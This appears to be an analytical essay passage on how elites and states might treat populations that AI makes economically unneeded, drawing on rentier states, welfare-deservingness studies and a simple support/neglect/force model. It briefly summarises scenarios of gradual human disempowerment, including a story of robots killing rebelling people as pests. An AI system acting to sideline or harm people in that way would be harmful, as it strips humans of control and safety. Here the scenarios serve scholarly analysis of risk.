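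In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari suggested that twentieth-century states built mass health care and schooling partly because they needed healthy soldiers and workers. In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), he wrote that it is "much harder to struggle against irrelevance than against exploitation". People whom nobody employs cannot strike, which is how exploited workers can make their employer lose money until he gives way.

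Harari says resistance would be harder for people who are not needed, which leaves open the possibility that it could succeed. In April 1977, disabled Americans occupied a government building in San Francisco for more than three weeks to demand rules against discrimination, and the government issued the rules. The protesters could not organize a strike, but they could embarrass officials, and they had votes and allies. A population that lost its economic value could still use these methods as long as the authorities tolerated protest and somebody was paying attention.

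*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) describes a kind of neglect that could begin well before machines replace most workers. Lechuga López and Lara expect AI systems to use digital records to make more and more decisions about credit, insurance, supply contracts and public benefits. People without such records would become economically invisible. For example, if a market trader deals only in cash, a bank's software cannot assess her and refuses her a loan. Without the loan, she cannot expand into a business that keeps accounts, so her next application fails too. This could happen even if she is as useful to her customers as ever and nobody at the bank thinks badly of her.

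They sketch three futures for the Global South, their term for regions at a disadvantage in the world economy:

1. In the best case, expert advice, education and medical knowledge become so cheap that it no longer matters where a person is born.
2. In the worst case, the economy no longer needs large human populations. Companies may still want a region's land and minerals, but they bypass its people instead of exploiting them.
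3. In the middle case, AI enriches those who already have advantages, while informal workers gradually lose their connection to the wider economy.

Lechuga López and Lara consider the middle case the most plausible, so their remark about bypassing people is not their forecast. Their claim that colonialism depended on people is also too general, because settlers in most of North America wanted land, not labour. People have therefore been bypassed before, and the North American example suggests that this is most dangerous for those who live on something valuable.

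AI can also make people more visible. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government used machine learning on satellite images and mobile phone records to find poor people who had no tax records or payslips, and sent them money by phone. This method could still miss people without a phone. Someone who wanted to help the market trader could use the same technology to find her. The hypothesis is most plausible where companies choose what their software detects and have no reason to include her.

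### Fear of an idle population

The sociologist Peter Frase describes a worse outcome in one of the scenarios in *Four Futures* (2016). He assumes that machines will do most of the work, then asks whether resources will be abundant or scarce and whether society will be equal or hierarchical. The four combinations are not forecasts. He calls the combination of scarcity and hierarchy "exterminism", a word he takes from the historian E. P. Thompson.

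In this future the rich live in comfort, served by machines, but the planet cannot support everyone at the same standard. The rich used to put up with the poor because they needed workers, but once machines do the work, the poor are only a danger to them. At first the rich retreat behind walls and pay for guards and prisons. Controlling so many people indefinitely is expensive, though, and Frase fears that the rich would eventually find it easier to kill them. He sees early signs of this in gated communities, mass imprisonment, heavily armed police and drone strikes.

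These signs are weak evidence for his mechanism. Governments imprison people and carry out drone strikes for many reasons, and America's prison population has fallen since about 2009 even though machines have kept improving. Frase's scenario also depends heavily on scarcity. If resources are abundant but society is still hierarchical, he expects a system he calls rentism, in which owners of patents and copyrights charge everyone else for using machines and designs. These owners would want the poor alive as customers. Frase's hostile future therefore requires that people be useless, frightening and in competition with the rich for something scarce, which makes it similar to Buchanan and Powell's model of exclusion by threat.

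### Loss of influence that nobody intends

Drago, Laine and Frase all assume that somebody powerful remains in charge, but Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without anyone deciding to take it from them. A company that lets AI make its investments outperforms one that waits for human approval, so its rivals follow. A government hands tax collection and then policing to AI because it is cheaper, or because a foreign rival has already done so. Each decision can seem sensible to the person who makes it, but together they remove the reasons economies and states have had to satisfy human wants.

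Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, perhaps on a state income, but have less and less say over what the economy produces or what the state does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Machines might outbid them for land and energy, and firms might stop making goods for customers who have little to spend. The owners of AI could eventually lose control too, so this prediction is not limited to people whom the owners don't need.

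*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story in which incidental harm of this kind kills almost everyone. Robots become the main producers and consumers, and growing food becomes less profitable than covering farmland with solar panels. Food runs short, although nobody wants people to starve. When some people rebel, machines kill them as pests, so the story also includes some hostile violence. Critch and Tsimerman wrote it to show that such an outcome is conceivable, and they do not estimate how likely it is.

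The weakest part of the case for gradual disempowerment is the assumption that people will mostly let it happen. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In the past, people who expected a technology to harm them have organised against it, and governments have sometimes given way. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major conflict before such systems exist. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence voters and laws, and states to use AI to prevent unrest. Jedlička is surely right that people will resist, but this does not show that they will win, and conflict could also give the powerful a reason to fear them.

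The predictions imply different reactions if a charity offered to feed people whom the economy no longer needed.

| Prediction | Assumed motive | Likely reaction to the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Drago and Laine | Supporting people brings no return | Accept, since it costs the powerful nothing |
| Lechuga López and Lara | None towards the people themselves, whom automated systems fail to register | Accept, although the charity may have trouble finding them |
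| Frase's exterminism | Fear of the poor and competition for scarce resources | Obstruct it if it helps the poor to survive or organise |
| Kulveit and colleagues | None, since competition drives each decision | Accept, unless machines outbid the charity for food and land |

### Would abundance make generosity cheap?

Optimists predict that AI will make the world so rich that the owners of AI can support everyone at hardly any cost to themselves. Sahoo and colleagues estimate that ending almost all extreme poverty would now cost about 0.28 per cent of world income. If world income grew tenfold and the cost stayed the same, that share would fall to 0.028 per cent, or less than 3 cents in every $100.

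By the welfare trade-off rule, very slight concern would then be enough. The weight needed to justify giving a dollar to someone living on $500 a year falls from 0.01 for a donor on $50,000 to this for a donor on $50 million:

500 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.00001

However, many people are already this rich, and extreme poverty still exists. The rich may doubt that their money would do any good, think that governments should pay, or want to spend it on something else. Official aid from rich countries also fell from about a third of one per cent of their national income in 1990 to 0.26 per cent in 2025. Extreme poverty fell enormously over the same period, but mainly because people in China and elsewhere earned more from their own work. If AI made that work worthless, the poor would lose the way most people have escaped poverty.

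Drago and Laine accept that abundance could soften the effects of losing power, but they argue that competition and greed have no natural stopping point, and that people should not trust an arrangement that leaves them powerless. Kulveit and colleagues add that some necessities could become more expensive. Suppose a hectare of land grows $2,000 worth of food a year, and the owner of a data centre would pay $20,000 a year to use it. Anyone who keeps it as farmland to feed the poor then gives up $20,000 a year instead of $2,000. Data centres would have to grow vastly beyond their present size to have this effect on farmland in general. Still, the cost of generosity depends on what else the owners could do with the same land and energy, not only on total wealth.

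The leaders of AI companies have often said they want to share the gains. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that AI could upset the balance of power between capital and labour. He suggested that everyone on Earth might receive a "compute budget", an allowance of computing power for running AI. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought the world would become rich enough to consider policies it could not afford before. Neither essay promises anyone an income. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told the *Guardian* in August 2025 that sharing the abundance fairly was more of a political question.

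Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more specific in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. He also called for progressive taxation, and suggested that companies might one day be able to keep paying employees who no longer produced economic value. He worried that democracy depends on the economy needing the whole population, and might stop working if that need disappeared. He therefore accepts much of the pessimists' premise and does not rely on private generosity alone.

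Private gifts would be too small in any case. In an invented example, seven founders each own 2 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion and give away 80 per cent of their shares. Their $112 billion would cover less than five months of the $304 billion a year needed to end most extreme poverty, and they would choose who received it. A tax would raise money every year and give people a legal claim to it.

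OpenAI's history shows that companies can revise a promise to share. From 2019 it limited how much its investors could earn, and any profit above the limit was to go to its non-profit parent. The limit would have mattered most if AI had come to dominate the economy. In October 2025 the company replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of them, then worth some $130 billion, and the right to more if their value rose more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation is one of the richest charities in the world and has said it will spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's dangers, but it no longer has a claim to all profit above a fixed limit.

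Elon Musk, whose companies develop the Grok models, has repeatedly predicted that AI and robots will bring a "universal high income", but this forecast does not commit him to providing one. In early 2025 he led the cost-cutting drive that broke up USAID, and boasted of feeding the agency "into the wood chipper". He thought the agency was wasteful and corrupt, so his opposition to it does not prove that he was hostile to the people it helped. Still, his conduct shows that a very rich man can oppose help even when it is cheap, since foreign aid took only about 1 per cent of the federal budget.

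### What oil states do with citizens they do not need

States that depend on oil revenue already resemble an automated economy. A small workforce, often foreign, can produce most of the government's income, so rulers have little need to tax or educate their citizens. Political scientists call these rentier states. The "intelligence curse" is named after the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with plentiful oil or minerals to grow more slowly and be governed worse than others.

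Some accounts exaggerate how badly such states treat their people. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries and which give citizens free schooling and health care. In Venezuela, poverty fell while oil prices were high and the government was spending heavily on the poor, and extreme poverty became widespread only after oil income collapsed in the 2010s. Venezuela is therefore an example of a government running out of money rather than ignoring its citizens while it had plenty.

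Drago and Laine recognise that oil states differ, but one of their main examples is doubtful. They cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, which they say has $24 trillion of untapped minerals while 73.5 per cent of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. But minerals still in the ground don't fund the government, and its actual revenue is small for a country of more than 100 million people. War has also done great damage there.

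A better comparison comes from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor while the president's circle kept the money. The comparison somewhat favors Oman, which began exporting oil in 1967, whereas Equatorial Guinea produced little before the 1990s. But Equatorial Guinea still had more than a decade of oil wealth, which could have paid for many clinics.

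Equatorial Guinea's rulers jailed and tortured opponents, but they seem to have neglected most other people rather than wished them dead. From 2004 they allowed and took part in a malaria campaign on the island of Bioko that oil companies helped pay for. Child deaths on the island fell by more than half within four years. If the rulers had wanted these children to die, they would have had good reason to refuse. The campaign also shows that they could have saved many lives earlier at modest cost.

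Strong institutions are a good explanation for why Norway stayed democratic after it found oil in 1969. It already had a stable democracy, working courts and an honest civil service. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with strong democracies did not. However, Norway doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its people, because oil provides only about 30 per cent of the government's revenue, compared with about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and most adult Norwegians work and pay tax.

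Institutions cannot explain Oman, where the sultan ruled without an elected parliament for most of the period. Eibl and Hertog point to fear of revolt. Rebels, many of them Marxists, had been fighting in the southern region of Dhofar since 1965. Sultan Qaboos, who overthrew his father in 1970, sent troops against them but also built wells, schools and clinics to win people over. Saudi Arabia's rulers seem to have reasoned the same way in 2011, when King Abdullah announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and benefits as protests spread through the Arab world.

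Shared identity may help explain who receives the money. Gulf rulers describe their citizens as members of one family, and some rulers may mean it. But Equatorial Guinea's president belongs to the Fang, the country's largest ethnic group, and most Fang are poor, so sharing an identity with the ruler was not enough to protect them from poverty.

The Gulf states also show that belonging and usefulness can be separate, because most of their private-sector workers are foreign. Migrants build the cities and clean the houses but receive few of the benefits that citizens get, even though the economy could do without many of those citizens. A migrant who protests or loses his job can be deported. Kuwait also has about 100,000 Bidoon, stateless people who mostly speak the same language as Kuwaitis and whose families have often lived there for generations. They have struggled to get the schooling,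 health care and jobs that citizens get easily. Legal citizenship therefore seems to matter more than culture or usefulness.

| Group | Effective democracy before oil | Serious threat of revolt | Citizens | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegians | Yes | No | Yes | Support |
| Omanis | No | Yes | Yes | Support |
| Most people in Equatorial Guinea | No | Little | Yes | Neglect, with repression of opponents |
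| Migrant workers in the Gulf | No | Little | No | Exploitation |

Four groups are too few to prove a theory, but they suggest that either democracy or fear of revolt can lead a state to share its oil money. Qatar's rulers have faced no comparable rebellion, yet they support their citizens lavishly, perhaps because the country has a vast income from gas and only a few hundred thousand citizens. This lends some support to the view that abundance encourages generosity, at least towards a small group that the rulers already regard as their own.

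AI makes the analogy with oil states less reassuring. Drago and Laine argue that fear of revolt would protect people less if governments could use AI to detect plots and drones to defeat uprisings. That would remove the motive that best explains Oman's generosity and leave people dependent on institutions that already worked when the wealth arrived. Oil rulers have also always needed human soldiers, many with families among the poor. Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution itself could weaken people's position, because citizens would depend on payments from the state while the state no longer depended on their taxes.

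Even good institutions at home would not solve the problem for people in other countries. A few companies in the United States and China build most of the leading AI systems, but most of the people whose labour these systems could replace live elsewhere and cannot vote in either country. Drago and Laine doubt that any state would extend a basic income to foreigners, and expect a person's country of birth to matter even more than it does now. Norway, which is among the most generous donors in the world, gives about 1 per cent of its national income in aid but keeps its oil fund for Norwegians.

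## Would neglect last, or turn into hostility or support?

Neglect can end quickly, as it did in Dhofar when Oman's new sultan faced a rebellion there. The controllers of AI could likewise come to fear people they had ignored, want the land those people live on, or resent paying for them. One or two controllers might also decide to look after them.

### Neglected regions at the ballot box

*The Revenge of the Places That Don't Matter* (2018), by the economic geographer Andrés Rodríguez-Pose, describes how neglected people can frighten the powerful. He argued that economists and officials had given up on declining industrial towns and rural areas and had advised the people there to move to big cities. Many could not or did not want to. Their votes helped bring about Brexit and Donald Trump's first presidency, which alarmed governments far more than decades of local decline had.

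*The geography of EU discontent and the regional development trap* tests the idea on up to 1,166 European regions. It compares each region's growth in income per head, productivity and employment with growth in the EU, in the region's own country and in its own past. A region gets one point for each of these nine comparisons in which it grew more slowly. Regions with higher scores between 2001 and 2018 gave more votes to parties firmly opposed to the EU, after adjustment for education, age, migration and other differences. A simple plot of scores against votes showed no significant relationship, so the result seems to depend on those adjustments. *Populism in Place*, which covers the United States as well as Europe, also finds that populists do best in communities in long-term decline.

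Other things being equal, the hardline parties won more votes in richer regions, and long stagnation mattered more than a brief slump. People apparently resent losing a position more than never having had one. If so, the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces would cause more trouble than Li's highlanders in Sulawesi, whose labor was never in demand in the world economy.

However, these voters always had some leverage because their votes counted. According to Brookings' *Trump again won counties representing a minority share of national GDP* (2024), the parts of the United States that are less productive than the big cities now form the base of its governing party. People who cannot vote where the decisions are made would have to find a more dangerous way to get attention.

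Politicians can respond to such a revolt by spending more on struggling regions, but the results are mixed. Gold (2025), in *It Should Be About the Economy*, reports that EU spending on poorer regions reduces the vote for right-wing populists in European elections, although other researchers have found no clear effect. President Biden's administration also steered large investments towards struggling regions, but his party lost the 2024 election. Many of the projects had only been announced by then, and in a 2023 survey 70 per cent of respondents had heard little or nothing about one of his main spending laws.

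People in the regions that received EU money saw their own economic prospects much as others did, but they trusted democratic institutions more. Gold takes this as a sign that voters want governments to respond to them, and argues that transfers can replace lost income more easily than lost prospects. An allowance from the owners of AI might therefore keep people alive but not stop them from protesting.

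### Resentment of people who live on transfers

If machines could do every job better than people, workers' share of national income would fall steeply, according to the research that *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) draws on. Few people own much capital, so many would need transfers, and those who paid for the transfers might see the recipients as free-riders.

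Petersen, Sznycer and colleagues tested what triggers this resentment in *Who Deserves Help?* (2012). They asked 207 Danish students to imagine a man on welfare. Some students read nothing more about him. Others read that he had always worked, had injured himself on the job and was keen to return. The rest read that he was healthy, had never held a regular job and did not want one. The students then said how much anger and compassion they felt towards people like him, and whether officials should make stricter demands of him, such as job training. The table gives average answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

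| Man on welfare | Wanted stricter demands | Anger | Compassion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No details | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Injured and keen to work | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Healthy and unwilling to work | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

Left-wing and right-wing students disagreed about the man they knew nothing about, but mostly agreed about the other two. *Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare* (Aarøe and Petersen, 2014) found the same pattern between nations, using similar descriptions with about 1,000 people in the United States and about 1,000 in Denmark. When given no details about the man, Americans were harsher than Danes, but two sentences about his effort removed the difference.

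In surveys of both countries, Petersen and colleagues found that people who thought welfare recipients were lazy felt anger, contempt and disgust towards them. Once the researchers accounted for the overlap between these emotions, only anger was clearly linked to perceived laziness. On their theory, anger motivates people to make free-riders contribute, whereas contempt and disgust motivate people to avoid them. Most resentment of dependants would then lead to demands that they work or train, rather than attempts to get rid of them. But contempt was strongest towards recipients who seemed both lazy and incompetent, and someone might come to see people outperformed by machines that way.

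People who lose their jobs to machines get some sympathy at first. *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology* (Werfel, Witko and Heinrich, 2022) found in an American experiment that respondents blamed a worker less for losing his job to technology than for losing it to another American, and that those who blamed him less were more willing to support unemployment benefits for him. His children may get less sympathy. If they grow up after the jobs have gone, they will be healthy adults who have never held a regular job, which matches most of the description that made Danish students angry. They also could not show that they were willing to work by applying for jobs, because there would be none. The experiments that used this description changed several facts about the man at once, so they cannot show how people would judge someone who was eager to work but had nothing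 to apply for.

Graduates may get less sympathy than others. In a survey of 3,916 Americans, Hope, Kleider and colleagues (2026) found that respondents were less inclined to give welfare to people with a university education. This matters if AI takes over office work before manual work.

Politicians can influence these judgements. Grand, Fink and Tiemann (2023), in *Deservingness Heuristik oder Automatismus*, found that descriptions of claimants affected opinion across 23 countries, and warned that self-interested politicians could exploit this. Responses varied, however, in *Deservingness heuristics drive redistributive choices, but weights on recipient effort vary*, where participants could give away money they had earned. When they could see how hard the recipient had tried, most considered both need and effort, but they gave effort different weights.

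Resentment of free-riders also requires people who think of themselves as contributors. It would probably be worst during the transition, when millions still worked and paid taxes to support millions who did not. If almost nobody worked, only the owners would be left to feel cheated. The form of the payment may matter too. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, whether or not they work, and Alaskans tend to regard it as their share of the oil rather than as welfare.

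### When someone wants the land

Between 1968 and 1973, Britain removed the entire population of the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean so that the United States could build a military base on Diego Garcia. The 1,500 to 2,000 islanders had lived mainly by working on coconut plantations. Few officials in London or Washington had given them much thought until military planners wanted an island, preferably without inhabitants. The officials expelled the islanders without hating them or thinking them dangerous, and left most of them in poverty in Mauritius and the Seychelles.

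People who live on something valuable can therefore go from being neglected to being removed without anyone coming to fear them. For AI, the valuable things would be sites for data centres and the energy to run them. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world total, and expected their use to more than double by 2030.

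A rough calculation shows how far this is from a general shortage of land. Suppose that solar farms supplied all of it, and that they yielded 8 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The data centres used an average of about 47 gigawatts in 2024, so the panels would cover

47,000,000,000 ÷ 8 ≈ 5.9 billion square metres

or 5,900 square kilometres. The world has about 16 million square kilometres of cropland, so even if the owners put every panel on a field, they would take less than 0.04 per cent of it. Their demand would have to double about eight times before it took a tenth. At the pace the agency expects, that would take some 40 years, and owners would presumably use deserts and nuclear power as well.

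Local competition could come much sooner. Data centres already use more than a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity. Owners want sites with cheap power, water and good connections, so people who live near such sites and have weak title to their land are most at risk. Most other excluded people would be in no one's way for a long time.

### A model of the choice

These possibilities can be put together in a simple model. Suppose that the controllers of AI act as one and have to decide what to do about a population they do not need. As in the welfare trade-off rule, *w* is the weight they give to these people's welfare, *b* is the benefit of supporting them and *c* is the cost. The controllers also face a probability *p* of serious unrest, which would do damage *D*. They could prevent it by force at a cost of *F*, or by concessions at a cost of *K*. They decide as follows:

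1. If *w* × *b* > *c*, they support the population.
2. If not, they compare the expected loss from unrest, *p* × *D*, with *F* and *K*. If the loss is greater than the cheaper of the two, they choose the cheaper one.
3. Otherwise they neglect the population.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. One unit is what $1 billion is worth to the controllers. Supporting everyone costs 100 units. The controllers are so rich that a dollar is worth 1,000 times as much to a recipient as to them, so the benefit to recipients is 100,000 units. Unrest would do 500 units of damage.

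| | Great wealth, small positive weight | Near-zero weight, no serious unrest | Near-zero weight, unrest, cheap automated force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (*w*) | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Value of support to controllers (*w* × *b*) | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of support (*c*) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected loss from unrest (*p* × *D*) | 0.01 × 500 = 5 | 0.01 × 500 = 5 | 0.2 × 500 = 100 |
| Cost of force (*F*) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
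| Cost of concessions (*K*) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Choice** | Support | Neglect | Force |

In the first case, the controllers value a stranger's welfare at a five-hundredth of their own, which is enough for them to help. In the second, they have no reason to do anything. In the third, they are equally indifferent and turn violent only because unrest has become likely and force requires few resources. Frase fears this turn to violence, but it can happen without the scarcity he assumes. If force required 80 units, the same controllers would make concessions.

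A weight too small to produce support can still prevent violence. Suppose the controllers in the third case had a weight of 0.0005, and force would harm the population by 100,000 units. Support would be worth 50 units to them, less than they would lose by providing it. But they would also count the harm from force as a loss of 50 units. Their total loss from using force would then be 70 units instead of 20, so they would prefer concessions, at a loss of 60.

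Concessions may look exactly like support while they last. Controllers who made them only out of fear would stop once the danger passed, while those who cared would continue. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) examines the case of fear in more detail, following the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In the model, a ruling elite concedes just enough to make revolt not worth the risk. No revolt ever happens, but the possibility of one determines every concession. The paper acknowledges that such a model cannot explain the revolts that do occur, and points to Russia before 1917 as a case where the rulers refused to give way.

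Acemoglu and Robinson also asked why anyone would trust an elite to keep paying once a crisis was over. They argued that nineteenth-century European elites gave poorer men the vote because it made redistribution hard to reverse. People facing the controllers of AI would be wise to demand something that is also hard to take back, such as shares, land or control of a power station, while they could still cause trouble.

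Controllers might also be able to persuade people not to resist. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority approval and can pay to change what voters want. In the model, as AI makes persuasion cheaper, a single elite divides the public faster, because an evenly split public is cheap to tip one way or the other. Rival elites may sometimes prefer a united public, because a rival would find it harder to win over later. A divided population could remain neglected for a long time, because its members would struggle to agree on what to demand.

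### If AI makes everything cheaper at once

AI could lower the cost of supporting people, the cost of using force, and the chance that a revolt succeeds. The outcome depends on how far each one falls, though optimists tend to stress the first and pessimists the other two. The next table again uses invented numbers and assumes that support is worth only 1 unit to the controllers.

| | Support | Concessions | Force | Expected loss from unrest | Choice |
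|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 80 | 100 | Concessions |
| Support becomes much cheaper | 10 | 6 | 20 | 50 | Concessions |
| Force becomes much cheaper | 50 | 30 | 5 | 50 | Force |
| Force becomes much cheaper and revolt hopeless | 50 | 30 | 5 | 2 | Neglect |

Every quantity is lower in the last three rows than in the first, but each of those three rows has a different outcome. In the last row, which is perhaps the least expected, complete control could make neglect persist. Making revolt hopeless removes the motive for both concessions and violence, since nobody needs to suppress people who pose no danger.

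The conditions in the second row would also help people whose controllers cared about them a little, because a tenth of the weight would then be enough to justify support.

It is hard to say which row is most realistic. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that campaigns against governments succeeded more often when soldiers and police refused to carry out orders. Machines that always obeyed would remove the possibility of refusal. But cheap technology can also help the weaker side. Rebels in Myanmar have used commercial drones against a much better equipped army. Whether AI makes revolt hopeless depends partly on whether the excluded can get capable systems of their own.

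The controllers would also act on the danger they perceived, which might differ from the real danger. Buchanan and Powell point out that people err on the side of alarm and that some leaders gain from spreading it. If controllers in the second case of the first table thought the chance of unrest was 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, they would expect to lose 25 units, so they would spend 20 on force against people who had done nothing.

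The model's least realistic assumption is that the controllers act as one. With several controllers, neglect continues only if all of them decline to help, while support may need just one who is willing and rich enough. Suppose there are twenty, each can afford the whole bill, and each independently has a one in ten chance of caring enough to pay it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

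Ending most extreme poverty would cost roughly $300 billion a year. Nobody today could pay that for long, but someone might be able to if AI made its owners far richer. Even then, the calculation overstates the chance that the population would be supported. People at the top of the same industry may share the same outlook, so their choices would not be independent, and each may wait for another to pay. A hostile controller could also stop a generous one, or attack the population on his own.

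### Could the excluded live by trading with one another?

People whom the economy no longer needs would still need things from each other. A baker and a dentist who have lost their customers can serve each other, and better machines don't make them worse at their work. Cheap machine-made bread would ruin the baker only if her neighbours could afford it, and for that they would need something to sell to the owners of the machines. If they have it, they are not entirely superfluous. Otherwise, they have a reason to buy her bread.

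This argument holds only if the baker can get flour, fuel and somewhere to put her oven. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from roughly 25 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960, as tractors and cars took over their work. Horses could still eat grass, but the pasture belonged to people who had other uses for it. Owning the things they need to live would save human beings in a similar position.

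The amounts of land and energy are modest. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimated in *Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy* (2020) that a decent life for everyone in 2050, with housing, health care, schooling and transport, could require about 15 gigajoules of energy per person a year. This averages about 480 watts, which 60 square metres of solar farm could supply at the yield assumed above. Ten million people would therefore need about 20,000 square kilometres of average cropland, roughly the area of Wales, and 600 square kilometres of panels. The cropland figure assumes modern farming with fertiliser and machinery, and the energy figure assumes very efficient buildings and equipment.

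Many people own nothing like this. More than half the world's population lives in towns and cities, and a former office worker who rents a flat has no field to farm. The office workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI may therefore be less able to support themselves than poor farmers who have always lived partly outside the market. They would have to get land while they still had savings or votes.

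They would also need the law to let them keep their land. A land tax payable in money could force them to sell, particularly if data centres drove up the land's value. Even secure rights offer little protection unless someone enforces them. Brazil has recognised a protected territory for the Yanomami people of the Amazon since 1992, but thousands of illegal gold miners moved in while the authorities did little to stop them. The miners polluted rivers and brought malaria, and in January 2023 the government declared a health emergency because so many Yanomami were sick and malnourished. By contrast, the people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal live without trade, and Indian law forbids outsiders to approach. They survive partly because the island can feed its small population and contains little that others want.

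Losing trade would hurt larger populations more. Cuba and North Korea both lost most of their trade with the Soviet bloc around 1991. Cubans went hungry and lost weight, and more than 50,000 developed nerve damage linked to poor diet. But the state rationed food, people grew vegetables on vacant city land, and there was no famine. In North Korea, hundreds of thousands starved to death. The country had less good farmland than Cuba and a harsher climate, its farms relied heavily on imported fuel and fertiliser, and its rulers gave priority to the army. Both governments still needed their people, so neither country is an exact parallel.

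People can survive being ignored, then, if they already have enough land and energy, can get most of what they lack from neighbours, and have someone to protect them from intruders. Neglect is deadly for people who depend on supplies that others control and can cut off, as Bengal's landless labourers depended on the rice market. Even in a village that could feed itself indefinitely, people with type 1 diabetes would die within weeks if nobody outside would sell or give them insulin.
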